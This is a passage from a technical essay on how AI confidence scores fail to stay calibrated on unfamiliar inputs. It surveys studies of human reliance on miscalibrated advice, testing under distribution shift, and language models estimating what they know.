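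Only 26% of the people with the overconfident AI noticed that it was overconfident. Most thought its confidence scores were appropriate. People in this group adopted wrong suggestions 41% of the time, compared with 28% in the well-calibrated group, and the AI's help raised their accuracy by only 7.2 percentage points instead of 11.9. Because the AI was equally accurate in every group, the smaller gain must have come from how people used the scores.

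Other results suggest a weaker connection between displayed confidence and behavior. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but by at most 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that a displayed confidence level helps people adjust their trust but isn't enough on its own to improve joint decisions.

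How often people follow wrong advice also varies widely. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions together with AI systems, wrong AI advice misled the humans in only 1.7% of the cases in which they were right at first. The humans relied on surface signals, such as whether the AI's explanation contained quotations. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports an experiment on "cognitive surrender" in which 359 people followed a chatbot's advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. The two rates for wrong advice are not directly comparable, because the 1.7% counts only cases in which people already had the right answer. But they suggest that people with knowledge of their own are harder to mislead.

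*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on reliance on AI, with 3,132 participants. The participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. Some could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that barely appear in online text so that the model would almost always be wrong.

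In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In a replication with recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. Across conditions with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. In one of the experiments, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 rose from 29.6 without AI to 75.9 with it.

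In the fourth experiment, participants without AI or a financial incentive declined to answer 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. With AI, they declined 2%, got 11% right and got 87% wrong. Some of the extra errors replaced an "I don't know", but others must have replaced right answers.

When participants won ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one, they consulted the AI less often and their accuracy with AI improved. In the fourth experiment, with a reminder of the payment on every question, the share of questions they declined to answer rose from 2% to 8% with AI and from 32% to 41% without it. In the final experiment, the advice appeared automatically, and without payments people declined 1% of the questions, compared with 35% when they had no AI.

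These numbers don't measure the usual accuracy of AI advice, because the researchers chose questions to make the model fail. Three newer models they checked all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The experiments also don't test an uncertainty indicator. Participants saw an answer without a separate confidence score, so no error was flagged. IBM Think, which interviewed Capraro, points out that the study offers no evidence on whether uncertainty labels would have helped. The study does show how people can behave when an answer is wrong and carries no warning, as in a silent failure.

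### Learning to correct the indicator

People who use a system every day might learn that when it reports 90% confidence, it is right only 70% of the time. Li and Steyvers (2026) examine this possibility in *Learning to Trust*. Their 200 participants watched moving dots, saw an AI's judgment of which color was most common and its confidence score, and then said whether the AI was right. Each color had the same number of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the score related to the AI's accuracy. They received feedback after each of the 50 trials.

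People working with an overconfident AI judged its answers correctly 55% of the time in the first ten trials and 87% in the last ten. The share of its wrong answers that they accepted fell from 62% to 19%. In another group, the AI was more likely to be wrong when its confidence was high. That group's accuracy rose only from 42% to 69%, and 44% of the participants never learned to use the confidence score properly.

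Li and Steyvers model what people learned as a curve that translates the AI's confidence $c$ into the accuracy $v$ that they expect of it:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The intercept $b$ is a person's basic trust in the AI, and the slope $w$ is their sensitivity to its confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the difference between the outcome and the expected accuracy. People can adjust to an overconfident AI by lowering $b$, but to adjust to the reversed scores they have to make $w$ negative, and many never did.

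This is a good answer to constant overconfidence, but it doesn't help much with silent failure on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the physician has learned from familiar scans that diagnoses given with a confidence of 0.9 are correct about 90% of the time. On the new scanner's images, diagnoses with the same score might be correct only 60% of the time. She needs two curves relating confidence to accuracy and a way of knowing which one to use, which she can't learn from the score. She also gets far less practice than the participants did. If one scan in 20 is unfamiliar, she sees 50 unfamiliar scans only after 1,000 scans in total, and the true diagnosis may take months to emerge or never reach her.

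### Shared failure of answer and indicator

Confidence can stay high far from the training data, but the third premise is about the share of errors that the indicator catches. In Li and Hoiem's face task, an answer with 99% confidence was 12 times more likely to be wrong if the person was outside the familiar age range. Errors overall were only about five times more frequent, so the error rate rose more sharply among these high-confidence answers than across all answers.

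But the two kinds of failure don't always occur together. Li and Hoiem also trained a classifier to detect objects in photographs from one collection and tested it on similar photographs from another. Its error, by a measure based on average precision, rose from 19.5% to 45.5%, while its calibration error rose only from 0.005 to 0.010.

*When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects in another way. The researchers gave five language models 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. They then replaced the right answer to each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer", which the models should now have chosen. The models mostly picked one of the remaining wrong answers instead.

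For GPT-5, the newest of the five, wrong answers with a stated confidence of at least 0.8 rose from 3.4% to 18.6% of all questions. Total errors rose just as steeply, so this increase alone does not show that the indicator became worse at flagging errors. The last two columns of the next table, calculated from the published rates, show the share of errors with a stated confidence below 0.8, which is the share that a user with that threshold would have checked.

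| Model | Errors, normal | Errors, right answer removed | Share of errors flagged, normal | Share of errors flagged, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17% | 81% | 80% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 62% | 17% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 63% | 16% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B | 50% | 76% | 1% | 0% |

Calibration can break down even when a model's confidence scores flag nearly as large a share of its errors as before. That share barely changed for GPT-5 and rose for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, so confident errors increased mainly because there were more errors overall. But GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 19% while its average confidence fell only from 0.81 to 0.69, which raised its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.04 to 0.60.

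This was a test of missing information more than of unfamiliar inputs, since all the questions came from the same examinations. Still, it shows that a rise in confident errors is weak evidence for the third premise unless one also knows the total number of errors. A weaker form of the argument can hold without that premise. If the clinic's indicator caught 90% of all errors everywhere, 5% of the scans would still produce a third of the silent failures.

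### Other warnings

A physician may recognize an unfamiliar input without help from the indicator, because the image looks odd or because she knows that the new scanner arrived last week. Liu, Lai and Tan expected people to be better at spotting a model's mistakes on unfamiliar cases, and they tested this with 1,296 participants per task. People agreed with wrong predictions less often on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones in the two tasks about reoffending, but not in the task about professions, which people understand much better.

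Even the positive result is ambiguous, because Liu, Lai and Tan counted agreement in all conditions, including those in which participants never saw the prediction. Lower agreement may only mean that people and the model made different mistakes. People with AI assistance never did significantly better than the AI alone on unfamiliar cases. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) cites a contrary finding by Chiang and Yin that people relied on a model more on unfamiliar inputs, where it performed worse.

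In the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, an indicator light misled the operators, and other warnings did not help. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure in the reactor's cooling system and then stuck open. The President's Commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported later that year that a light on the control panel had gone out when the power that opened the valve went off. The operators concluded that the valve had closed, but the light depended on the power supply, not on the valve's position. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted.

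The light was accurate as long as the valve responded to commands. It was wrong only when the valve stuck, the one situation in which the operators badly needed it.

The pipe behind the valve also reached 285 °F (141 °C), and one of the plant's emergency procedures listed 200 °F as evidence of an open valve. The operators discounted the reading because a small leak normally kept the pipe hot. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones.

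The premise that nothing else warns the user is often false if taken literally, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that no other warning is clear enough to outweigh the indicator. The accident shows that a second signal must be one people still take seriously, though a single case can't show how often other warnings fail to outweigh the indicator.

### Rare inputs and value-at-risk

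Unfamiliar inputs matter little if they are rare enough, even when all four premises are true. If 5 scans in 1,000 are unfamiliar instead of 50, and everything else is unchanged, the unfamiliar scans cause 1.8 of the 5.8 silent failures, or about 31%, and the familiar scans deserve more of the clinic's attention. At these error rates, unfamiliar scans cause half of the silent failures once they make up about 1.1% of all scans. Anyone who claims that silent failure on unfamiliar inputs is the main danger therefore needs to estimate how common such inputs are.

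A count of errors doesn't measure how much harm each one does, though, and it is based on a fixed share of unfamiliar cases. Banks' use of value-at-risk before the 2008 financial crisis shows why both simplifications can mislead. Value-at-risk estimates how much a portfolio might lose. If a bank's one-day value-at-risk at the 99% level is $10 million, its losses should exceed that amount on only one trading day in 100.

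In April 2008 the hedge fund manager David Einhorn, who was betting against the investment bank Lehman Brothers, attacked value-at-risk in a speech called *Private Profits and Socialized Risk*. He compared it to an airbag that works all the time, except in an accident. In his example, someone offers odds of 127 to 1, on a stake of $100, that a coin will not come up heads seven times in a row. The chance of seven heads is 1/128, or about 0.8%, so the person offering the bet has a more than 99% chance of winning $100. Their value-at-risk at the 99% level is zero, but they can lose $12,700.

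The bet is fair because its average gain is zero, and nothing about it is unfamiliar. Value-at-risk correctly measures one narrow aspect of risk but leaves out how large the rare losses are. In the years before 2008, many banks' estimates also had a separate fault that is closer to the subject here. The banks based them on recent data, which came from a period of calm markets and rising house prices. When conditions changed, the same change that made the banks' investments lose value also made their risk estimates too low.

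Einhorn also argued that value-at-risk encourages banks to take excessive but remote risks. A trader can stay within a value-at-risk limit by choosing bets like the one on seven heads. Users of an indicator may therefore move towards the cases it misses, making dangerous cases more common. Something similar could happen at the clinic without bad intent. If the classifier is highly confident on the new scanner's images, the clinic may well buy more of those scanners.

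Value-at-risk is easier to check than the clinic's confidence score, because a bank knows its actual loss by the end of the day and can count how often losses exceed the estimate. At the 99% level this should happen on two or three trading days a year, and the Basel Committee's 1996 supervisory rules treated ten or more such days as a sign of a faulty model. A bank can therefore detect failures afterwards, though by then it may have lost too much for the discovery to help.

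### When an indicator is worse than none

An indicator that misses most of the errors on unfamiliar inputs may still be better than none, depending on what users would do without it. Suppose that without an indicator, the physician would check the scans in her own way and catch half of the errors on both familiar and unfamiliar scans.

| Errors missed per 1,000 scans | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Total |
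|---|---|---|---|
| No indicator | 19 | 10 | 29 |
| With indicator | 3.8 | 18 | 21.8 |
| Difference | −15.2 | +8 | −7.2 |

The indicator prevents 15.2 misses on familiar scans and adds 8 on unfamiliar ones. It does net harm only if a miss on an unfamiliar scan is more than 15.2/8 = 1.9 times as harmful as one on a familiar scan. That could easily be true if the unfamiliar scans come from patients with a rare and aggressive disease, but it is much less likely if they differ only in the make of the scanner. With 5 unfamiliar scans instead of 50, the indicator prevents 15.9 misses and adds 0.8, so a miss on an unfamiliar scan would have to be about 20 times as harmful for the indicator to do net harm.

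The extra 8 misses arise because the physician stops doing her own checks, which caught 50% of the errors on unfamiliar scans, and relies on an indicator that catches 10%. If she kept checking unflagged scans and still caught 8 of the 18 errors there (44%), the indicator would do no harm even on unfamiliar inputs. The harm therefore depends less on which errors the indicator misses than on how much people stop checking for themselves.

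None of the experiments on reliance described above measured that quantity. Marcoccia and colleagues compared people with and without AI answers, but did not vary whether the answers came with an indicator. In the first experiment by Li, Yang and colleagues, every group saw a confidence score. The example assumes a catch rate of one half, and a different rate could change the verdict on a real indicator.

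### Needless doubt and ignored alarms

The same evidence on reliance shows that underconfidence can do as much harm as overconfidence. One group in the city experiment had an AI that was right 70% of the time but reported an average confidence of only 60%. They rejected correct suggestions 83% of the time, compared with 73% in the well-calibrated group. The AI raised their accuracy by 6.5 percentage points, slightly less than the 7.2 points in the overconfident group.

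In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams erred more often by trusting the AI too little than by trusting it too much. They missed 3.9% of the opportunities to correct themselves with the AI's help, more than twice the rate at which it misled them. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* cites a study in which people made more accurate decisions when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Exaggerated confidence can help when people trust a system too little.

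Warning people about the indicator has a similar drawback. In a second experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback after each practice task. About three quarters now recognised the problem, and people with the overconfident AI adopted fewer wrong suggestions. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers, whose accuracy had not changed, and rejected more of the right ones. Their overall results did not improve significantly.

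Many people regard silent failure as worse than needless doubt because it is harder to notice. The physician can count how many flagged scans had been read correctly and adjust the threshold, but she never looks again at the errors she has accepted. This is a reason to look harder for silent failures, though it doesn't justify accepting any number of false alarms.

The number of extra reviews needed to avoid silent failures depends on how precisely the clinic can pick out the unfamiliar scans. If it knows which ones come from the new scanner, the physician can review all 50. She then catches the 18 errors that the indicator missed, and does at most 48 additional reviews.

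The trade-off is much worse if the clinic can only raise the confidence threshold for all scans at once. Suppose the indicator now flags half of the errors on unfamiliar scans instead of 10%, but also flags another 20% of the correct diagnoses on familiar scans. The physician has at least 182 more scans to review, and these contain hardly any errors. Not counting a few extra errors flagged on familiar scans, the number of flagged errors rises from 36.2 to 44.2. If the extra work makes her overlook more than 18% of the flagged errors, she catches fewer errors than she did before the change.

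## Why good calibration on familiar data leaves the question open

Whether the clinic should use its indicator depends on how many errors the indicator catches on scans from the new machine, which the clinic probably doesn't know. The clinic has plenty of scans from the old machine with confirmed diagnoses, and the indicator may have an ECE of 0.01 on those. What can the clinic infer from that about the new machine?

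### Indicators that agree on every familiar case

The clinic can infer very little about how an indicator will perform on unfamiliar scans from its calibration on familiar ones. A calibration test on familiar scans uses only the confidence values that the indicator gives to those scans. For any indicator, there is another possible one that gives the same values to every familiar scan but different values to unfamiliar ones. Both would get the same test result, so the result gives the clinic no reason to believe it has one rather than the other.

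The earlier classifier with a single input $x$ was trained on inputs between −3 and 3, and its confidence was $1/(1 + e^{-x})$. Indicator A uses this formula for every input. Indicator B uses it between −3 and 3 but gives 0.5 everywhere else, so at $x = 10$, A gives 0.99995 and B gives 0.5. Because the two agree on every familiar input, they have the same ECE, Brier score and AUROC on any test set of such inputs, however large.

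B's greater caution doesn't make it better. A's high confidence may be right, as in the earlier tumour example, and B then raises a false alarm. Testing on familiar data can't show whether this is the case either.

The argument matters in practice only if training really produces rival indicators that behave alike on familiar data and differently elsewhere. Imagining a rival is not enough, since one can always invent an indicator that fits everything observed so far and fails next week. Nobody stops trusting a thermometer because of that possibility.

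D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different networks that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. The network the developer gets depends on arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers that set the initial weights. They varied only such choices in systems for image recognition, medical imaging, language tasks and predictions from patient records. Performance on familiar data stayed the same, but performance on stress tests, which use inputs designed to check a particular behavior, differed from one network to another in all of these applications.

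A better-known reason for failure on new data is that the training data contain a misleading clue. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous. All networks that do as well as possible on such photographs will use the marks, so they will all fail in the same way when the marks are gone. With underspecified training, by contrast, the data allow a good solution, but some networks may still fail while others do not.

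This evidence doesn't match the argument exactly. Two networks with the same average performance can still make different errors on familiar cases, so closer testing on familiar data might distinguish some of them. D'Amour and colleagues also studied predictions in general rather than confidence. But the softmax score is computed from the same logits as the answer, so networks that process an unfamiliar image differently will usually differ in confidence too. Ensembles use this, since their members tend to disagree where the training data don't constrain them.

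### Severe tests

A familiar test set still provides good evidence for some claims, and the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo offers a way to identify them. In *Severity as a basic concept in philosophy of statistics* (2024), she argues that passing a test is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the test would probably have found the claim flawed if it were flawed. She calls this probability the test's severity, a term she takes from Karl Popper, who in her view never defined it adequately. If a method was practically certain to agree with a claim whether or not the claim is true, Mayo calls the result "bad evidence, no test" in *Beyond Probabilism and Performance* (2018).

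How severe a test is depends partly on the claim being tested. Suppose the clinic collects 100 scans whose diagnoses have a confidence of 0.8, and accepts the indicator if between 72 and 88 of those diagnoses are right. An indicator that is calibrated on the scans in the test passes about 97% of the time. Now suppose the indicator is calibrated on the old scanner, and there are two possibilities for the new one. In the first, the indicator is calibrated there too. In the second, only 60% of the new diagnoses at that confidence are right.

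| Claim | Scans in the test | Chance of passing if the claim is true | Chance of passing if accuracy is really 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated on the old scanner | Old | 97% | 1% |
| Calibrated on the new scanner | Old | 97% | 97% |
| Calibrated on the new scanner | New | 97% | 1% |

The first row, in which 0.6 is the accuracy on the old scanner, describes a severe test. In the second row, the same 100 scans provide no evidence about the claim, because the indicator passes just as often when the claim is false as when it is true. Using 10,000 old scans would make the first test more severe but would not improve the second.

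Mayo's example of a test without severity comes from Duke University, where more than 100 patients signed up between 2007 and 2010 for trials that promised to choose chemotherapy with a prediction model. A student later reported that the developers had removed over half of the original samples and kept those that fitted the model best in validation. When researchers at another cancer center kept the training and test data properly apart, the predictions were no better than chance. The clinic is acting honestly and has removed nothing, but its old scans, like the Duke test set, do not include the cases that could have revealed the flaw.

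*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares machine-learning benchmarks with psychological and educational tests. It treats a benchmark as a measuring instrument, and holds that researchers can draw wider conclusions from its scores only if they consider the conditions that make those conclusions valid. For the clinic, the condition is that confidence and accuracy are related in the same way on both scanners, which is what the clinic is trying to find out.

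Mayo also argues in *Severity* (2019) that if a test was highly capable of finding flaws and found few or none, the result is evidence for the claim. Good results on unfamiliar scans can therefore support an indicator, but they are evidence only about the flaws those scans could have exposed.

A severe test does not always need new kinds of data; changing the mix of cases can be enough. Mayo (1996) argues more generally in *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* that novelty is neither necessary nor sufficient for a severe test.

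### A change in the mix of cases

Suppose the clinic's indicator gives a confidence of 0.8 to many scans, half of them from outpatients and half from emergency patients. The classifier is right on 90% of the outpatient scans and 70% of the emergency scans. Overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.8, so the indicator is perfectly calibrated on these scans. Then the outpatient department moves to another building, leaving only emergency patients. Accuracy falls to 0.7, but the indicator still gives a confidence of 0.8.

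As in the earlier screening example, only the proportions of familiar kinds of scan have changed, so a detector that looks for unusual images would find none. But here the disease can be equally common in both groups, and the classifier can have the same accuracy in each.

If $w$ is the share of outpatients, accuracy is $0.7 + 0.2w$ and the calibration error is $0.2\,|w - 0.5|$. The next table compares this indicator with one that reports 0.9 for outpatients and 0.7 for emergency patients.

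| Share of outpatients | Accuracy | ECE, always 0.8 | ECE, 0.9 or 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0% | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |

With the original mix both indicators have an ECE of zero, so a clinic that looked only at ECE could not choose between them. But here other measures on the same familiar data do distinguish them. The constant indicator has a Brier score of 0.16 and an AUROC of 0.50, while the other has 0.15 and 0.66. Better still, the clinic could calculate accuracy separately for the two groups of patients, a kind of stratified evaluation that D'Amour and colleagues count among their stress tests. This is a severe test of whether the indicators would stay calibrated if the mix changed, and it needs no new scans.

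Splitting the old scans into groups requires the clinic to know which groups matter. If accuracy differs between morning and evening scans and nobody compares them, the problem stays hidden. And no way of splitting the old scans can distinguish indicators A and B, because they agree on every one of those scans.

### Testing under shift as a norm

In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues published what was, as far as they knew, the first large comparison of uncertainty methods under shift, though others had already tried such methods on unfamiliar inputs. They suggested that evaluating uncertainty is "most meaningful under conditions of distributional shift", because post-hoc recalibration does well on data like the calibration set but can fail after even a mild change, and such changes are common once a system is in use.

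They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, including blur and noise, at five intensities each, which gave 80 distorted versions of each test set. They set the temperature on ordinary held-out images and did not adjust it afterwards. Their ensembles had ten networks. They also tested predictions of whether people would click on online advertisements, simulating shift by randomly replacing some of the categories in the data.

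The table gives the ECE across the distorted versions. A quarter of the versions had an ECE below the lower quartile, and a quarter had an ECE above the upper quartile.

| Data and method | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no correction | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| CIFAR-10, temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| CIFAR-10, ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
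| ImageNet, no correction | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| ImageNet, temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| ImageNet, ensemble | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks, no correction | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Ad clicks, temperature scaling | 0.055 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Ad clicks, ensemble | 0.044 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling gave good calibration at low distortion intensities but poor calibration at high ones. On CIFAR-10, the upper quartile of its calibration error is eight times the lower quartile. Distortion reduced accuracy more than confidence, so the distorted images needed a higher temperature, but there was no way to tell from the ordinary images how much higher. Temperature scaling and ensembles had similarly low calibration errors at low intensities and differed substantially only as the distortion grew, so a test on familiar images alone would have missed most of the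 difference.

In the study, temperature scaling was better than no correction at every quartile on both sets of photographs. It made calibration worse only on the advertising data, where ensembles didn't improve calibration either, though they did have a better Brier score. People sometimes overstate these results by citing the study as showing that temperature scaling doesn't work under shift.

Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks to test whether ensembles do better simply because they are larger. This brought no improvement at medium or high intensities of shift. An ensemble of five networks was enough to get most of the benefit.

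The ranking of methods was less stable on handwritten digits. Stochastic variational inference, which learns a distribution over the network's weights, had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but the best Brier score on strongly rotated or displaced ones. Someone choosing a method by its results on ordinary digits would probably have rejected it. But it was hard to get working on ImageNet and did very badly on the advertising data, so its success under one shift did not predict its performance on other tasks.

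The norm matters most when shift is likely. If the clinic's scanner, patients and diseases never changed, familiar scans would be the right test, and results on blurred images would be irrelevant. Ovadia and colleagues reported results on both familiar and shifted data, and did not propose dropping the familiar data.

### Unfamiliar faces, breeds and species

Artificial blur is a convenient shift to test, but most users worry about people and things missing from the training data. Li and Hoiem studied this independently at the same time, using the splits by age, breed, species and source described earlier. They too set the temperature on familiar images only. The table shows the ECE before and after temperature scaling (TS), and for an ensemble of ten networks with TS.

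| Task | Familiar, before | Familiar, TS | Unfamiliar, before | Unfamiliar, TS | Unfamiliar, ensemble with TS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.109 | 0.087 | 0.077 |
| Cat or dog | 0.010 | 0.004 | 0.078 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Type of animal | 0.048 | 0.012 | 0.187 | 0.118 | 0.080 |

Temperature scaling partly carried over to unfamiliar images, removing 20% to 37% of the calibration error there, compared with 64% to 75% on familiar ones. This is more favorable than the usual reading of Ovadia and colleagues, and Li and Hoiem recommend the method. But the calibration error on familiar images doesn't indicate how much error remains on unfamiliar ones. The gender classifier had an ECE of 0.004 on familiar faces and 0.087 on faces outside the age range, about 20 times as much.

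One of Li and Hoiem's failed attempts is the most direct evidence for the underdetermination argument. They wanted the temperature to rise with an image's novelty, so that confidence would fall further on unusual images. They used the formula $T(x) = T_0 + T_1 \cdot \text{novelty}(x)$ and chose $T_0$ and $T_1$ on the familiar validation images. The best $T_1$ was usually zero, which reduces the formula to ordinary temperature scaling. They suspected that the validation images contained too little novelty to determine the right value.

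To check, Li and Hoiem broke their own rule and chose both numbers with the help of unfamiliar images. Cross-entropy on the gender task was then 0.297, compared with 0.328 for ordinary temperature scaling and 0.313 for the ensemble, both tuned on the same images. The method could have helped all along, but nothing in the familiar data showed a reason to use it. Li and Hoiem therefore advise developers to obtain a small validation set from a different source.

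### The case for trusting familiar results

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Minderer and colleagues, who in 2021 measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Two of the families, vision transformers and MLP-Mixer, do not use the convolutions of older image networks. They were among the best calibrated on ordinary ImageNet images, and their calibration deteriorated more slowly as the images became more distorted.

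Larger models were slightly less well calibrated than smaller ones on familiar images, but in most model families they were better calibrated under strong distortion. Minderer and colleagues also tested the models on newly collected ImageNet-style photographs, on drawings, cartoons and sculptures, and on photographs chosen because an older network got them wrong. If no other model beat a given model on both accuracy and calibration on ImageNet, none did on these three sets either.

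They concluded that one can "reasonably hope" for good calibration on familiar data to carry over to shifts that nobody anticipated. If they are right, the underdetermination argument matters much less in practice. Familiar data still could not, in principle, rule out a network that is poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data, but developers would rarely choose one.

This is compatible with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that better calibration on familiar data does not usually carry over to unfamiliar data. They compared ways of correcting or averaging much the same network, while Minderer and colleagues compared different networks. A correction fitted to familiar images can improve the calibration score on those images without changing what the network has learned, whereas a better architecture may improve calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

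Minderer and colleagues found that pretraining a network on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million left its ECE on ImageNet at 0.0185. That counts against the idea that more data automatically improves calibration. But ordinary ImageNet images were familiar in both cases, so the result doesn't settle whether the newer models had simply seen so many images that little was unfamiliar to them.

The hope has a narrower basis than it may appear. Calibration still generally got worse with distortion, even in the best families. The best model on familiar images can remain among the best elsewhere while its confidence values become less accurate. The physician, who has one classifier and a fixed threshold, needs those values to stay accurate. Minderer and colleagues also base their hope on good calibration under anticipated shifts, not just on familiar data, and they could establish the pattern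 only by testing on unfamiliar images. A developer who uses that pattern is relying on their out-of-distribution tests and assuming that her model and data resemble theirs. That assumption would need separate evidence for language models.

They also report a practical comparison that weakens the case for worrying about calibration at all. One network had an error rate 8 percentage points lower, the other had an ECE 0.009 lower, and users could decline low-confidence answers at a fixed cost. As long as users declined no more than 70% of the answers, the more accurate network had the lower total cost. This is hardly surprising with such a small difference in calibration. Under a shift that pushes the ECE to 0.2 or more, the result could be different.

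### Satellite images under cloud

Out-of-distribution tests of calibration are not standard in every field. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) examined 152 papers on geospatial foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images for use in many tasks. None of the papers reported a measure of calibration. The field's benchmarks for changed conditions measure only accuracy.

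Lehmann and colleagues' own study, from August 2026, covers 16 pretrained image encoders, which turn images into lists of features. Most are geospatial models or networks pretrained on everyday photographs. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained a linear classifier on top of each, using four datasets with labels such as types of land use. They then added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels. They set the temperature using 400 clean images per dataset, because developers rarely have labelled examples of the conditions a model will face later.

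| Encoders pretrained on | ECE, clean images | ECE, cloud at level 3 | ECE, cloud at level 3, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite or aerial images | 0.034 | 0.400 | 0.403 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.038 | 0.241 | 0.251 |

On clean images, the two groups were practically equal. On cloudy images, both were badly overconfident, the geospatial models much more so, and temperature scaling made no useful difference to either. Average accuracy across all 16 encoders fell from 0.84 to 0.34. Rejecting the least confident 10% of answers also stopped helping as conditions got worse, because many wrong answers had high confidence.

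Lehmann and colleagues also ranked the 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again under cloud. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. About 64 of the 120 pairs of encoders kept their order, where chance would give 60. Rankings by accuracy were more similar, with a $\tau$ of 0.39. Each of these values is very uncertain with so few encoders, but the rankings became less similar as severity increased for all three types of distortion.

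This seems to contradict Minderer and colleagues, but the choice of models probably explains part of the difference. Their study ranged from a 2012 network to the best models of 2021, so its models had large differences in quality that could carry over to unfamiliar data. Most of the encoders in the newer study scored close together on clean images, and when models are nearly tied, their order is partly a matter of chance. A user choosing among the current leading models usually faces such near-ties. Results on familiar data can help her avoid a clearly worse model, but they may not help her much in choosing among the rest.

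The study has limits. The clouds were artificial, and at the highest level they covered the whole image, so even a perfect classifier might have lacked the information to answer. The loss of accuracy would then have been unavoidable, though a better indicator would have reported low confidence. Motion blur did less harm, and 13 of the 16 encoders still had an ECE below 0.2 at level 3. Lehmann and colleagues did not retrain the encoders themselves, which might have changed the results.

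Ensembles helped less than they had in 2019. They reduced the error somewhat at level 3, but for one geospatial model a small reduction became a small increase at level 5. The five members of each ensemble shared one encoder and differed only in the linear classifier on top, which limited how much their predictions could differ. Ovadia and colleagues had found something similar on CIFAR-10, where two methods that modelled uncertainty only in the network's last layer had a median ECE of about 0.135, slightly worse than no correction.

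Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which represents uncertainty about the classification rule, had a larger effect. It roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but raised the ECE on clean images from 0.036 to 0.108. A developer who could test only on clean images would have chosen the linear classifier, and users in cloudy regions would have got the worse indicator.

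## How far language models' confidence carries over to new tasks

The clinic's classifier does one task, so its unfamiliar inputs are mostly scans from another machine or another group of patients. A language model may be asked about Roman history, then tax law, then arithmetic, and no developer can fit a confidence signal on every kind of question beforehand. A signal amounts to general self-knowledge only if it works on subjects that weren't used to fit it and reflects the particular model's abilities as well as the question's difficulty. A signal could meet either condition without the other, and the experiments below test the first.

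In an early experiment, reported in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), Lin, Hilton and Evans trained a language model to state its confidence on one kind of arithmetic and tested it on other kinds of arithmetic.

### Learning which questions a model can answer

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question. The models make this estimate from the question alone, before writing any answer.

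To get training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question from the model and graded them. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know". The cross-entropy loss for that question is then lowest when P(IK) is 20/30, or 0.67. They added a small output layer to predict P(IK) and trained the whole model along with it.

The labels record how often the model succeeds, which is not quite the same as what it knows. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model picking numbers at random would be right about three times in four.

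The researchers first trained on questions from TriviaQA, a large trivia collection, and then tested P(IK) on short arithmetic problems, Python programming tasks, LAMBADA (completing a story passage), and GSM8K (school math word problems). In a second run, they trained on every task except GSM8K. The results are for their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters.

| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, broader training | Brier score, trained on trivia | Brier score, broader training |
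|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

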